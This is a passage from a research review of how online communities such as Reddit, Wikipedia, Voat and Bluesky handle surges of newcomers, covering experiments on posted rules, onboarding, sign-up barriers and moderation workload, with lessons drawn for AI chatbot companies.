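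A surge can also create a need for new rules when the volunteers who would write them are busiest. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-run wikis and independent social media servers. Growth or decline often prompted these leaders to change their rules, but their decisions also depended partly on how much work they could take on.

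Only one of the 12 people interviewed for the NoSleep study described himself as a former member, so the study includes almost no one whom the surge drove away, a weakness the researchers admit. It also includes no newcomers, since all 12 had joined by 2013. The researchers did not compare NoSleep with a subreddit that lacked its moderators, community spirit or tools. They offer their three reasons as propositions for others to test.

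### Ten subreddits before and after

In a larger study of the same kind of event, Lin and colleagues collected 45.7 million comments from ten subreddits, including NoSleep, that Reddit had made defaults. Some grew enormously. NotTheOnion, for example, went from about 240,000 subscribers to more than three million in a year. Reddit's administrators typically decided which subreddits to add, so the researchers treated the change as a natural experiment. When a community grows in the ordinary way, it may be attracting people because it is already improving, which makes it hard to tell what the newcomers changed.

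For every subreddit and month, they calculated the average comment score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. They then ran a regression, a statistical method that splits an outcome into the contributions of several factors:

average score = subreddit's usual level + effect of the period + effect of heavy moderation.

The three periods were the six months around the change, the 12 months before those and the 12 months after. Ten subreddits over 30 months gave 300 monthly observations. A month counted as heavily moderated if more than about 10.4 percent of comments had been deleted, as happened in a quarter of the observations. The regression gives each subreddit its own baseline, so it compares each community with its own past rather than with the others.

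They ran the same regression on the share of comments that contained a complaint, such as "stupid post". The top row below gives the baseline subreddit's starting level, and the other rows give changes from that level.

| | Average comment score | Comments with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Before the surge, light moderation | 4.88 | 1.21% |
| During the surge | −0.35 | −0.11 points |
| In the following year | +0.30 | −0.10 points |
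| Heavy moderation | +0.61 | −0.04 points (could be chance) |

Scores fell about 7 percent during the surge but ended about 6 percent higher than they started, and complaints became slightly less common. Lin and colleagues conclude that these communities changed little.

The evidence for the dip is stronger than the evidence for the recovery. A score adds up votes, so it can rise simply because more people are reading. Scores also rose steadily at Facepalm, a subreddit of similar size that never became a default, and the regression has no term for a general upward trend. The later gain of 0.30 may therefore have nothing to do with how the communities handled their newcomers. Facepalm had no comparable dip, however, which makes it more likely that the surge caused the one in the default subreddits. But the ten subreddits became defaults on only two days, four in July 2013 and six in May 2014,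 so anything else that changed across Reddit at those times would look like an effect of the surge.

Lin and colleagues also did not separate the votes of newcomers from those of established members, and they acknowledge that happy newcomers may have outvoted unhappy established members. The link between heavy moderation and higher scores may exist because good moderation pleases readers, but deleting a bad comment also stops it from collecting downvotes, which would raise the average by itself.

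To test whether the communities lost their character, the researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together into themes. They measured how far each subreddit's mix of themes differed from that of Reddit as a whole. The distance was about 0.26 before the surge and changed by less than 0.01 in either later period. Given the margins of error, the data are consistent with a drop of up to about a tenth of that distance, but not with a collapse.

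A topic model detects what people talk about, not whether they follow the rules. On NoSleep, a comment praising a frightening story is on topic but breaks the community's most important norm. If thousands of newcomers had posted such comments, the measure might hardly have changed.

Lin and colleagues found that the more people commented in a subreddit, the more they crowded around a small share of its posts. They linked any two people who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month, then looked at how unevenly these links were distributed. The exponent that describes this distribution, which falls as crowding increases, dropped by about 10 percent with every doubling of active commenters. The pattern also held at Facepalm, so it seems to come with size rather than sudden growth. The University of Alabama's *Reddit Study Shows How Growth, Aging Affect Online Communities* reports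 Elliot Panek's similar finding that discussion on Reddit concentrates among fewer contributors as groups grow and age. If members enforce the rules by voting and reporting, crowding presumably leaves fewer people to notice violations on quieter posts.

Subscriber counts also exaggerate some of these surges, because many people whom Reddit subscribed automatically never commented. On DataIsBeautiful, the number of people commenting each month tripled in the year after the change. On NoSleep, that number jumped at first and then rose by only 8 percent over the year. NoSleep's regulars therefore had to absorb one large group of newcomers, which was more like the yearly arrival of new users on Usenet each September than the continuous influx that later replaced it.

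More basically, Reddit may have chosen communities that could already cope. Lin and colleagues concede that they could study only subreddits that Reddit selected, and that a broad, accessible topic may have helped a subreddit get selected. Administrators would also have had little reason to show every new user a failing community. Adjusting for each subreddit's usual score doesn't solve this, because well-run communities may differ from others in both their starting scores and how strongly they react to a surge. The safest conclusion is that well-run communities with broad appeal usually survive a surge.

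Kiene and Hill (2017), in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, welcomed the results as a quantitative test that supported the NoSleep propositions. That reading is generous, because every subreddit in the sample had moderators and voting, and the regression tested only how much was deleted. It couldn't show what happens to a community without votes or without a shared sense of purpose.

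### Floods that last half a day

Reddit's front page causes shorter surges in a much wider range of communities. Its r/popular feed shows busy posts from across the site to millions of people. *Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,306 posts that reached the feed from 1,320 subreddits. On average, these posts had 45 times as many comments, 42 times as many removed comments and 70 times as many newcomers as other posts in the same communities.

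Those figures show the difference between a harm count and a harm rate. Removals rose 42-fold, which is a lot of work for volunteers, but they rose slightly less than comments did. Removals per comment seem to have stayed about level even though newcomers per comment rose by about half, although dividing one average by another gives only a rough estimate. Either the newcomers behaved about as well as everyone else, or the moderators were too busy to remove everything they normally would.

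A later audit of the same feed suggests that the rate does rise. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) counted both toxic and removed comments, and found that together they made up a larger share of the comments on posts nearer the top of r/popular.

These disruptions lasted about 12 hours. At the peak, the typical subreddit's comment rate was 85 percent above normal. The effects were shorter and milder in communities that had stricter moderation or had appeared on r/popular before. Moderators of repeatedly featured communities may have learned from earlier surges, but those communities may also differ in other ways. In an earlier study, Chan, Atreyasa and colleagues (2022), in *Community Resilience*, found that large subreddits were less affected than small ones, but that subreddits of similar size reacted very differently from one another.

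### A community that outgrew its moderators

The subreddit r/antiwork, which discusses labour rights and the exploitation of workers, grew through news coverage. In October 2021, it gained more than 330,000 subscribers in two weeks, a 57 percent increase. In *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore*, Medlar, Liu and Głowacka (2022) analysed about 12 million comments from 2019 to mid-2022 to see how this growth affected the discussion.

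Long-standing members complained that screenshots of people quitting their jobs had replaced serious debate about a society with less work. The topic models showed a smaller change. The three biggest topics, which were quitting, Reddit itself and mental health, were the same before, during and after the surge, and topics common to all three periods accounted for 61 to 74 percent of the discussion. Leisure made up 8 percent of the discussion before the surge and then disappeared as a separate topic, which fits the complaints, but discussion of capitalism and socialism held steady at about 7 percent during the surge and fell only later.

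Medlar and colleagues excluded deleted comments from their analysis, so the results can't show whether rule-breaking increased. They may also have missed subtler changes. They cite research on r/WallStreetBets, a forum for amateur investors, where newcomers during a similar surge in 2021 wrote shorter comments with more emojis than established members did.

A Fox News interview on 25 January 2022 damaged the subreddit r/antiwork. Members widely criticised the performance of Doreen Ford, the long-time moderator who appeared on the programme. The subreddit lost 38,228 subscribers in one day, and the number of comments fell by almost half within days. Disgruntled members founded a rival subreddit, r/WorkReform, which gained over 400,000 subscribers in 24 hours.

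The surge may still have played a part. Many users had noticed that the moderators held more radical views than the newer members, who mostly wanted better jobs. Rapid growth had left a small group of volunteers moderating a much larger community that did not share their aims, and the interview made this difference obvious. The data can't confirm this explanation, but a study of scores or topics would miss this kind of failure until it happened.

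### When the newcomers set the norm

Voat, a copy of Reddit that launched in 2014 and promised very little moderation, fared much worse. Whenever Reddit banned a large hateful or conspiracist community, some of its members moved to Voat. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined how four of these waves affected six Voat communities with harmless subjects, such as funny pictures, video games and technology.

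A classifier rated each message from 0 for harmless to 1 for hateful or abusive. In Voat's funny community, the average rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in 2018 and then levelled off. Each active user counted equally in the monthly figures, so a few prolific abusers can't account for the rise. On Reddit's equivalent forum, the average stayed flat at about 0.13. Topic seems to have mattered as well. Over the whole period, Voat's funny community was 1.8 times as toxic as Reddit's, while its technology community was hardly more toxic than Reddit's.

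The newcomers took over because they made up 60 to 80 percent of active users in most periods and mostly talked to one another. Few of them became prominent. In most months, fewer than 5 percent had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of existing users. In mid-2015, about a third of the connections in these communities joined a newcomer to an existing user. Random mixing would produce about the same share if four in five users were newcomers, so that figure alone doesn't indicate separation. By August 2018, the share had fallen to 17 percent, a sign that the two groups were connecting less than they would by chance.

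After the wave of September 2018, the two groups began to mix again. By then, many of the users counted as "existing" were newcomers from earlier waves, because the researchers reclassified newcomers as existing users each time Reddit banned another large community. This relabeling alone could create a sudden shift, but the pattern also appeared when they defined newcomers by how recently each person had joined. The researchers think newcomers first overwhelmed the old norms, and later arrivals then adapted to the toxic norms that had replaced them.

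Tomašević and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. They couldn't follow individuals from Reddit to Voat, and people who chose a barely moderated site may have become more hostile there even without a migration. It is also unclear from the community-wide average whether the original members grew more abusive or were simply outnumbered. The newcomers were also unusual, since many came from groups that Reddit had banned for their behaviour.

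Even so, comparing Voat with NoSleep helps show the limits of voting. Both communities had votes, but voting protects a norm only as long as the people who hold it outvote those who don't. NoSleep also had moderators who applied a fixed standard regardless of who was in the majority, and in the simple model of enculturation, a norm needed that kind of enforcement to survive.

Tomašević and colleagues suggest limiting how much new accounts can post, or admitting newcomers in stages, during the short period before toxic norms take hold. Because most of the change came from ordinary newcomers, they expect these measures to work better than pursuing the most visible offenders. They did not test either approach.

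### How newcomers learn

Whether newcomers change a community or adapt to it depends on how people learn its norms, which researchers can study through language. In 2013, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues followed members of two beer-review sites. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes how members first adopt the community's language and then stop adapting, at a point that depends on how long they will eventually stay. The community's language keeps changing, so it becomes less like the language of its long-standing members. This might explain why people insist that a community was better when it was smaller, even where scores and topics have held steady. They may be noticing a real change that would have happened without a surge.

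*All Who Wander* (Tan and Lee, 2015) found an exception to this pattern. People who took part in many communities didn't drift away from each community's language, and by one measure they kept moving closer to it. Those who later left a community imitated its language better than those who stayed, so a newcomer who sounds like a regular may not be committed to the community.

Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, tested whether newcomers also influence the group. Their model treats each word a person writes as coming either from the community's own vocabulary or from that of other subreddits where the person was recently active. They fitted it to growing subreddits and checked how well it predicted comments by people whose comments were not used to fit it. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely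 words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model with influence in both directions scored 659 on average, compared with 735 for a model in which everyone conforms completely and 822 for one in which nobody conforms.

Most of the gap between the two best models comes from August 2018. In the other six months, they were within about 2 percent of each other. So newcomers bring outside habits, but conformity explains most of how people write. Koshy and colleagues also cite research in which newcomers to Reddit communities tended to match the level of toxicity they found there.

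In a study of nine hand-picked subreddits, conformity varied widely. Where the researchers had expected strong conformity, as in AskHistorians, which requires well-sourced answers, people drew about 85 percent of their words from the community's vocabulary. Where the researchers had expected little, the share was 40 percent. Strict rules may produce conformity, but specialised subjects do too, and the study can't separate the two effects.

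### What carries over to a chatbot

Koshy and colleagues suggest that online groups may influence people so strongly because votes and sanctions give almost instant feedback. Chatbot users mostly get no such feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for something unacceptable gets a reply from the model and perhaps a later warning from the company. No experienced user sees the request, votes it down or explains what is wrong with it. An AI company therefore can't rely on its users to hide bad material while its reviewers catch up, as NoSleep's moderators could.

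The same isolation also prevents the process that transformed Voat. A user who is abusive in a private conversation doesn't make the next user's conversation more hostile, however many such users arrive. Bad habits can still spread outside the product, as when people use public forums to share ways around a model's refusals, but the number of newcomers has a much weaker effect.

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, is somewhere between a forum and a chatbot, because its personalised feeds show each user different posts. When it launched a World Cup channel in June 2026, many users thought the company wanted to attract more men to a platform they considered mostly female. Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, analysed 262 comments about this from eight busy discussions. Some users had hardly noticed any newcomers, because their feeds kept different interests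 apart. Others couldn't get football out of their feeds, including one who had marked it as unwanted at least fifty times.

Of the 97 comments that proposed a way of coping, 52 involved training or filtering the feed, and only six involved explaining the platform's norms to newcomers. Zhou and Zhou chose the discussions and studied people's beliefs, so the counts don't show that behaviour on the platform changed. They do suggest that when software keeps users apart, as a feed does and a chatbot does even more, users turn to its controls and seldom teach one another.

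Defences that never needed other users transfer best to AI products. AutoModerator closely resembles an AI company's classifiers, and the limit of one story a day closely resembles its rate limits. A company can also recruit reviewers before a surge if it sees the surge coming. Lin and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both found that stricter moderation went with better outcomes, although neither study shows that it caused them. Without help from users, however, a company's software and staff have to do more of the work than a subreddit's moderators do.

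The research on how newcomers learn applies better to an AI company's employees than to its users. It still applies imperfectly, because a company chooses and pays its employees, while anyone can join a subreddit.

A larger difficulty is that these studies measured votes, topics, tone and deletions. Some of the worst harm a chatbot can do may happen in a polite conversation with someone in distress, where nobody breaks a rule. A community could score well on all these measures while such harm was increasing.

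## Experiments with rules and barriers for newcomers

Experiments can show whether a measure changes how people behave, which the Reddit studies of strict moderation could not. When researchers randomly choose which discussions or users receive a measure, they can attribute any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce to that measure. None of the studies below took place in an AI product, and most of the communities were not experiencing a surge, but an AI company could easily copy most of the measures tested.

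### Posting the rules

NoSleep's comment box reminded people of the rules, but the interviews couldn't show whether the reminder helped. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a test of a similar reminder on r/science, Reddit's forum for discussing new research, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. The study was later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

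For 29 days in August and September 2016, software randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would open with a short message. It warned that moderators would remove jokes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and it gave the number of moderators. The moderators had adjusted their own software so that they couldn't tell which discussions carried the message, because knowing might have led them to judge comments there more leniently.

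Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5 percent chance of following the rules, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The message raised that chance by about eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 percent on average.

These results suggest that the rate of rule-breaking fell while the number of violations rose. Without the message, about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments broke a rule. With it, those 100 comments would become 170, of which about 66 would break a rule. Matias acknowledges that removals of newcomer comments may have increased. His first analysis of the trial (Matias, 2016) estimated that removals of all comments rose by 36 percent in ordinary discussions, although that includes removals by software. A review team that is already behind could therefore be worse off if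 it posts the rules.

The main doubt is whether the message changed anyone's behaviour, because the software could track only people who commented. Clear rules may instead reassure polite people that a discussion is worth joining. If the original 100 commenters behaved as before and the message attracted 70 more, of whom 73 percent followed the rules, the overall share following the rules would rise to 61 percent although no one had changed their behaviour.

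The message's effects also varied widely by setting. In 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, a longer message reduced newcomer comments by about 65 percent and all removals by 29 percent. The sample was small and Matias had not planned the comparison, but an AI company still shouldn't assume that a notice will work as it did on r/science. It could check with an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users.

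Timing may matter too. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a simulated social media feed. The messages included appeals to empathy, reputation and social norms, and none significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. The r/science message appeared where people were about to write, named specific offences and was backed by real moderators. Any of these differences could explain its better result, as could the different outcomes the two studies measured.

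For an AI product, the most promising approach is to show a specific rule when it applies, for example when someone uploads a photograph of a real person to an image generator. A page of terms at sign-up is more like the messages that failed. Even a well-placed notice may have less influence in a chatbot than on a forum, because a chatbot's user hears only from a company, and Matias notes that people are expected to pay more attention to norms from groups they feel close to.

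### Welcoming newcomers

A community can also try to keep well-meaning newcomers long enough for them to learn its customs. English Wikipedia's Teahouse is a forum where newcomers can ask experienced editors for help. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018) describes a controlled experiment in which only some new editors were invited to the Teahouse. Both very active and less active newcomers were more likely to stay if they were invited, in the short and the long term.

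Similar efforts have mostly disappointed. Bayer (2021), in *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention*, reviewed a trial with 57,084 new accounts on French Wikipedia. Ready-made welcome messages had no significant effect on whether newcomers kept editing or how much time they spent, and adding an offer of personal help made no difference. The researchers suggested that the Teahouse result might be a false positive, because that study made several comparisons. If a measure does nothing, ten independent tests of it have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent threshold. The researchers also noted that both results could be right, since an invitation to a forum differs from a welcome message.

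How much users like such a measure is a poor guide to whether it works. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports a randomised trial of a Wikipedia tutorial designed as a game. Users loved the tutorial, but it did not increase their contributions. An AI company that judged a safety tutorial by its ratings could likewise conclude that it worked when it had not.

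Giving newcomers tasks looks more promising. The Signpost (2024) describes a Wikipedia homepage that offers beginners tasks graded from easy copy-editing to expanding short articles. Bayer reports that adding these tasks increased retention and first-week edits. The equivalent in an AI product would be a guided first use of a feature. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to keep their users, and these trials provide little evidence about safety because they measured retention and contributions rather than whether newcomers followed the rules.

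### Requiring an account

Barriers work differently, by making some people give up. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis (websites that visitors can edit) hosted by the company Wikia. Each had allowed editing without an account and then suddenly began requiring one.

The researchers compared each wiki with itself over the eight weeks before the change and the eight weeks after. Their model allowed every wiki its own curved trend over time and measured the jump at the moment of the change. They counted an edit as bad if another editor later undid it completely. For a typical wiki, the model gives these weekly figures:

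| | Before | After | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits later undone | 44 | 10 | −77% | −69 to −83% |
| Edits kept | 617 | 409 | −34% | −21 to −45% |

Under the new rule, the share of bad edits fell from 6.7 to 2.4 percent, but the wiki lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided (208 and 34 a week). Hill and Shaw put the ratio at seven, apparently because they divided all 242 lost edits by the 34 bad ones. Administrators would notice the drop in vandalism but could easily overlook the loss of good edits.

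Even people who already had accounts made 37 percent fewer good edits. Hill and Shaw think contributions from unregistered visitors, including poor ones, prompt regulars to join in.

The timing of the change could also explain the drop in activity, including among people who already had accounts. Administrators chose when to make the change and may have acted during an unusually busy or troubled period, in which case activity would have fallen anyway. The researchers checked for this and found no likely bias, but without a control group they could not rule it out.

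An experiment by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes it more plausible that barriers to newcomers can lead to a loss of good work. The foundation asked people to register before editing but didn't require it. New registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25 percent, according to the research page *Value of IP Editing*. Making it clearer that people could continue without registering reduced the loss to 15 percent.

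The price of any barrier depends on how common bad uses are:

good uses lost per bad use stopped = good uses per bad use × (share of good uses deterred ÷ share of bad uses deterred).

The typical wiki had 14 good edits for each bad one, so requiring sign-up deterred about six good edits for every bad one it stopped (14 × 0.34 ÷ 0.77). In the earlier filter example, one chatbot conversation in a thousand breaks a rule. If a sign-up requirement deterred the same shares of good and bad conversations there, it would deter about 440 good ones for every bad one it stopped.

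The company could instead add the extra step only to conversations that its filter has flagged. In that example, the filter flagged about 11 good conversations for each bad one, so the step would prevent about five good conversations for each bad one it prevented, fewer than if everyone faced it. It would miss any bad conversations the filter missed, but nearly all other users would be unaffected. An extra step before a risky feature helps in the same way, as long as bad uses make up a larger share of that feature's use than of use overall.

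Whether five or 440 is acceptable depends on the harm. Another editor can undo vandalism in seconds, which is partly why Hill and Shaw advise most wikis to stay open, but nobody can take back working instructions for a poison. Accounts also give an AI company a record that helps it recognise repeat offenders, a benefit the calculation leaves out. The indirect loss among existing users probably wouldn't occur in a chatbot, because its users don't respond to each other's contributions.

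### Extra steps before human review

A barrier can also protect reviewers. On Reddit, a banned user can appeal by sending the moderators a single angry line, and a moderator then has to investigate. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested a bot that made users do some of the work first.

The trial ran for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a photo-sharing subreddit with more than 29 million members. Of the 880 banned users who appealed, 438 had their appeals sent straight to the moderators as usual, while the bot sent the other 442 a form. The form asked them to explain what they had done, describe in their own words the rule they had broken, say how they would behave in future, and pick out acceptable comments from a list of five. Moderators saw these users' appeals only after they had completed the form, which typically took just under five minutes.

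| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form kept 70 percent of the appeals and nearly all of the abuse from reaching the moderators, while the number of successful appeals barely changed. To check who had given up, Atreja and colleagues trained a program on past appeals to predict whether an appeal would succeed based on its first message. When the predicted chance of success was ten points higher, the odds that the user completed the form were 40 percent higher.

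The main doubt is whether the form was fair to people who deserved a second chance. The difference between 48 and 42 successful appeals could easily be chance, but with so few successes, the data would also fit a true drop of about 40 percent. Atreja and colleagues conclude that people who abandoned their appeals were insincere or toxic, yet 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals were not toxic. Some may have come from people who struggled with a form in English, as the researchers acknowledge. The share of appellants who got any reply from a human also fell, from 60 to 24 percent.

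An AI company could use this approach for ban appeals and requests for sensitive features. It wouldn't shorten the queue of flagged conversations, because filters flag those without a user filling in a form. It would also be a bad idea for reports of harm. Research cited by Atreja and colleagues found that people who have suffered abuse already find reporting burdensome, and a longer form would keep the company from seeing the cases it most needs to see.

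The trial also ended a few months before ChatGPT came out. Atreja and colleagues chose open questions because it is harder to fake regret in a written answer than by ticking a box. A chatbot can now write a convincing apology in seconds, so the same form would probably stop fewer insincere users today.

### Ignorance and abuse

Someone who posts a joke on r/science without knowing the rules and someone who posts insults to upset people both add to the number of removed comments, but they need different treatment. Explaining the rule may be enough for the first person, but not for the second, who already knows it or doesn't care. With a chatbot, an abuser can even use a detailed explanation of a refusal to work out how to disguise the next request.

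Barriers based on effort don't distinguish between these people either, because they sort users by how much they want something. Many wiki vandals want a moment's amusement, and many banned users want to insult a moderator, so one to five minutes of extra work is enough to put them off. A fraudster who expects to make money with a chatbot's help will spend five minutes on a form, while a curious student may not bother.

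Such a barrier could even raise the harm rate if abusers are determined. Suppose it deters 34 percent of good uses, as on the wikis, but only 10 percent of bad ones. If one use in a thousand was bad at the start, the number of bad uses falls by 10 percent, but their share of all uses rises by about 36 percent. To stop determined abusers, a barrier has to require something harder to produce than effort, such as proof of identity or a clean record.

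Treating newcomers with good and bad intentions differently requires telling them apart. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) tried this on Wikipedia in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*. With help from volunteers, they rated about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, looking only at each newcomer's first editing session and without seeing its date. They sorted the newcomers into vandals, people doing damage for fun, well-meaning people who did poor work, and valuable contributors. The raters agreed poorly on the four categories, but 93.6 percent of ratings matched the group's on the simpler question of whether a newcomer had good or bad intentions.

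Intentions will be harder to judge in a chatbot than in an encyclopaedia, where an insult in an article has no innocent purpose. A question about a lethal dose could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning to use it. A user's response to a refusal may reveal more than the first request. Most people who have made an honest mistake will presumably drop the matter or explain themselves, and someone who tries twenty disguised versions is less likely to be confused. That is a reason to explain the rule after a first minor violation and restrict the account after repeated ones. This approach is no use for harms so severe that a single success is too many, and it doesn't suit a user in a crisis, who may be neither ignorant of the rules nor trying to abuse the product.

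### Defences that outlast the surge

Wikipedia's history shows how a defence against bad newcomers can also drive away good ones. The English edition grew from hundreds of active editors in 2001 to 56,400 in March 2007. The share of sampled newcomers who meant well fell from 92 percent in the first half of 2005 to 80 percent a year later, then stayed roughly level.

Wikipedia's editors responded with software. Bots began to undo obvious vandalism, and one of them, ClueBot NG, eventually removed more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Other tools queued suspicious edits so that a person could reject each one with a click.

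Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning Wikipedia newcomers who had work undone in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent and did not recover. The judges had the impression that most of the rejected newcomers had misunderstood Wikipedia's norms, so an explanation might have helped them.

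Wikipedia newcomers who tried to discuss a rejected edit on the article's talk page often got no reply from the editor who had rejected it. Editors who had rejected the edit by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010, while those who had used Huggle, a tool for reviewing edits quickly, replied 7 percent of the time on average.

Halfaker and colleagues argue that rejection, made worse by these tools, helped cause Wikipedia's decline. Newcomers whose edits were undone were less likely to stay, even if they had good intentions. But first-session rejections can't directly explain most of the drop. Even if every rejected newcomer had left for good, the increase in rejections from 6.1 to 18.2 percent would have lowered the share who stayed from 25.6 to about 22 percent. The share actually fell to 11.7 percent. Deleted articles, later rejections and a less welcoming atmosphere may account for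 some of the rest. Changes unrelated to the defences may also have contributed, since the study is observational and retention also fell over time for reasons its model didn't capture.

The rules the community had written during its growth also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011, they proposed only 16. Newer editors' changes to existing rules were especially likely to be undone.

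TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill tested whether Wikipedia was unusual by repeating most of the analysis on 769 of the largest wikis on Wikia. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), the average wiki also grew, levelled off and then declined. The researchers' post *Is English Wikipedia's 'rise and decline' typical?* (2018) explains that, over time, newcomers had more of their edits undone and were less likely to continue editing, and that the two trends were related.

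The replication makes the pattern much more credible, but not the explanation for it, because it used the same kind of observational data, which makes cause and effect hard to establish. If hundreds of wikis with very different histories follow a similar path, the cause may be something they share, such as age, rather than defences built for a surge. Later work by Hill's team points in that direction. A University of Washington summary (2025) describes how contributions rose steeply and then declined gradually after five to seven years on successful sites of very different sizes and topics.

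An AI company could still repeat Wikipedia's mistake by making a filter stricter during a wave of abuse and leaving it that way afterwards. The company would see the abuse fall, but many of the people it wrongly blocked would leave without complaining, so nobody would have a pressing reason to loosen the filter. Setting a date to review each emergency measure would help. The company could also copy the method that exposed the problem on Wikipedia by having a few people regularly judge a random sample of 100 newly blocked users, without knowing when each was blocked, and count how many had meant no harm.

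## How moderation work grows with users

The queue model was based on the assumption that flagged cases increase in proportion to use. A company that hires reviewers in proportion to its users will fall behind if cases increase faster than that, and can manage with fewer reviewers per user if they increase more slowly. Platforms publish counts that could show which happens, but many of these counts measure the work moderators did rather than the work waiting for them.

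### Work per post on large and small subreddits

Reddit keeps a private log of what moderators do with its built-in tools. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) uses these logs from 126 subreddits. In 84 of them, a bot already published the logs. The other 42 shared theirs after the researchers wrote to 400 randomly chosen subreddits. The logs contained more than three million actions by 967 accounts, 39 of them bots.

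Moderators of larger subreddits did more work in total. The rank correlation between subscribers and human moderation work was 0.64 for actions on posts and 0.67 for actions on comments, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The amount of work per post or per comment, however, had no detectable relation to size (−0.02 and −0.08). Human moderators took an average of 0.5 actions per post and 0.06 per comment. Their work therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of posts and comments, but not necessarily to the number of subscribers, many of whom never post.

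This compares large communities with small ones, and a single community that grows suddenly may fare differently. A subreddit with a million subscribers has usually had years to recruit moderators and set up bots. Bots performed 73 percent of the 25,812 moderation actions on an average day, and the subreddits that used them both to remove content and to manage discussions tended to be larger. Without bots, human work per post might well have risen with size.

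Bots also create work for people. On an average day, human moderators acted about 2,510 times to keep material up, by approving posts and comments or dismissing reports, and removed posts and comments about 2,300 times. One subreddit had set AutoModerator to remove about nine in ten comments as soon as they were posted, and its moderators then reviewed the removed comments to decide which to restore. An AI company that makes its filters stricter during a surge in users would similarly need people to check the extra false alarms.

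The number of moderators on a team is a poor guide to how much work it can handle. In one news subreddit, a single person did 72 percent of the moderation. If that person left during a surge, the team would lose almost three quarters of its working capacity.

The main weakness of the logs is that they record only the actions moderators took. If moderators have limited capacity, they may take the same number of actions per comment whether they are dealing with most of the rule-breaking or hardly any of it. To find out which, researchers need to check the comments that were left up.

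### Rule-breaking that nobody removes

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates how many rule-breaking comments remained on 97 of Reddit's most popular subreddits. The researchers used eight norms that moderators enforce almost everywhere on the site, including those against personal attacks, bigotry and pornographic links. Software first picked out suspicious comments, and people then judged a sample of them. People also checked 1,000 comments that the software had passed. About 1 percent of these broke a norm, and the researchers corrected their estimates for such misses.

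| | May 2016 to March 2017 | Late December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining comments that broke a norm | 6.25% | 4.28% |
| Norm-breaking comments that moderators removed | 4.86% | 10.54% |

In the earlier period, moderators left about 20 norm-breaking comments up for each one they removed. They could have doubled their removals just by finding more of these comments, even if users behaved the same way. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how much norm-breaking occurs.

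Reddit as a whole grew over the four years in which the figures improved, but these particular subreddits were probably no busier than before, so the improvement doesn't show that moderation kept up with growth. The earlier sample represents about 253 million comments over 11 months, or roughly five million a week. Park and colleagues estimate that over half a million norm-breaking comments stayed up in the last three weeks of December 2020. If those were 4.28 percent of all comments, the subreddits received about four million comments a week. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the subreddits had lost popularity and that troublemakers had moved to newer ones.

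A comparison between subreddits is more useful for judging the effect of load. Those with more moderators per comment had fewer violations left up, after the researchers allowed for topic. Assuming that they used natural logarithms, their model implies

rate of remaining violations ∝ (moderators per comment)^(−0.73).

If comments doubled and the number of moderators stayed the same, this formula would predict a rate about 66 percent higher, with a 95 percent range of roughly 19 to 131 percent. The prediction relies on a comparison between communities, which may not show how growth affects any one of them. Communities that recruit many moderators may also have politer members or care more about the rules. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that having too few moderators for the volume of comments could raise the harm rate as well as the harm count.

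Violation rates also varied by topic. Violations made up 0.9 percent of the remaining comments on AskHistorians and 14.5 percent on r/politics. A surge in users that shifts what people talk about could change the moderation workload more than the added users alone would.

Moderators also removed some kinds of violation far more often than others. In 2016 and 2017 they removed about 35 percent of comments with pornographic links but only 4 percent of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. The researchers point out that links are easy for software to recognise. A team under pressure may therefore remove a respectable number of comments while missing most violations that take judgement to identify.

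### Bluesky's user reports

One example of a growing service is Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. It was invitation-only until February 2024, when it opened to everyone. Users can report posts and accounts to the company, and the number of reports measures incoming moderation work more directly than the number of removals does.

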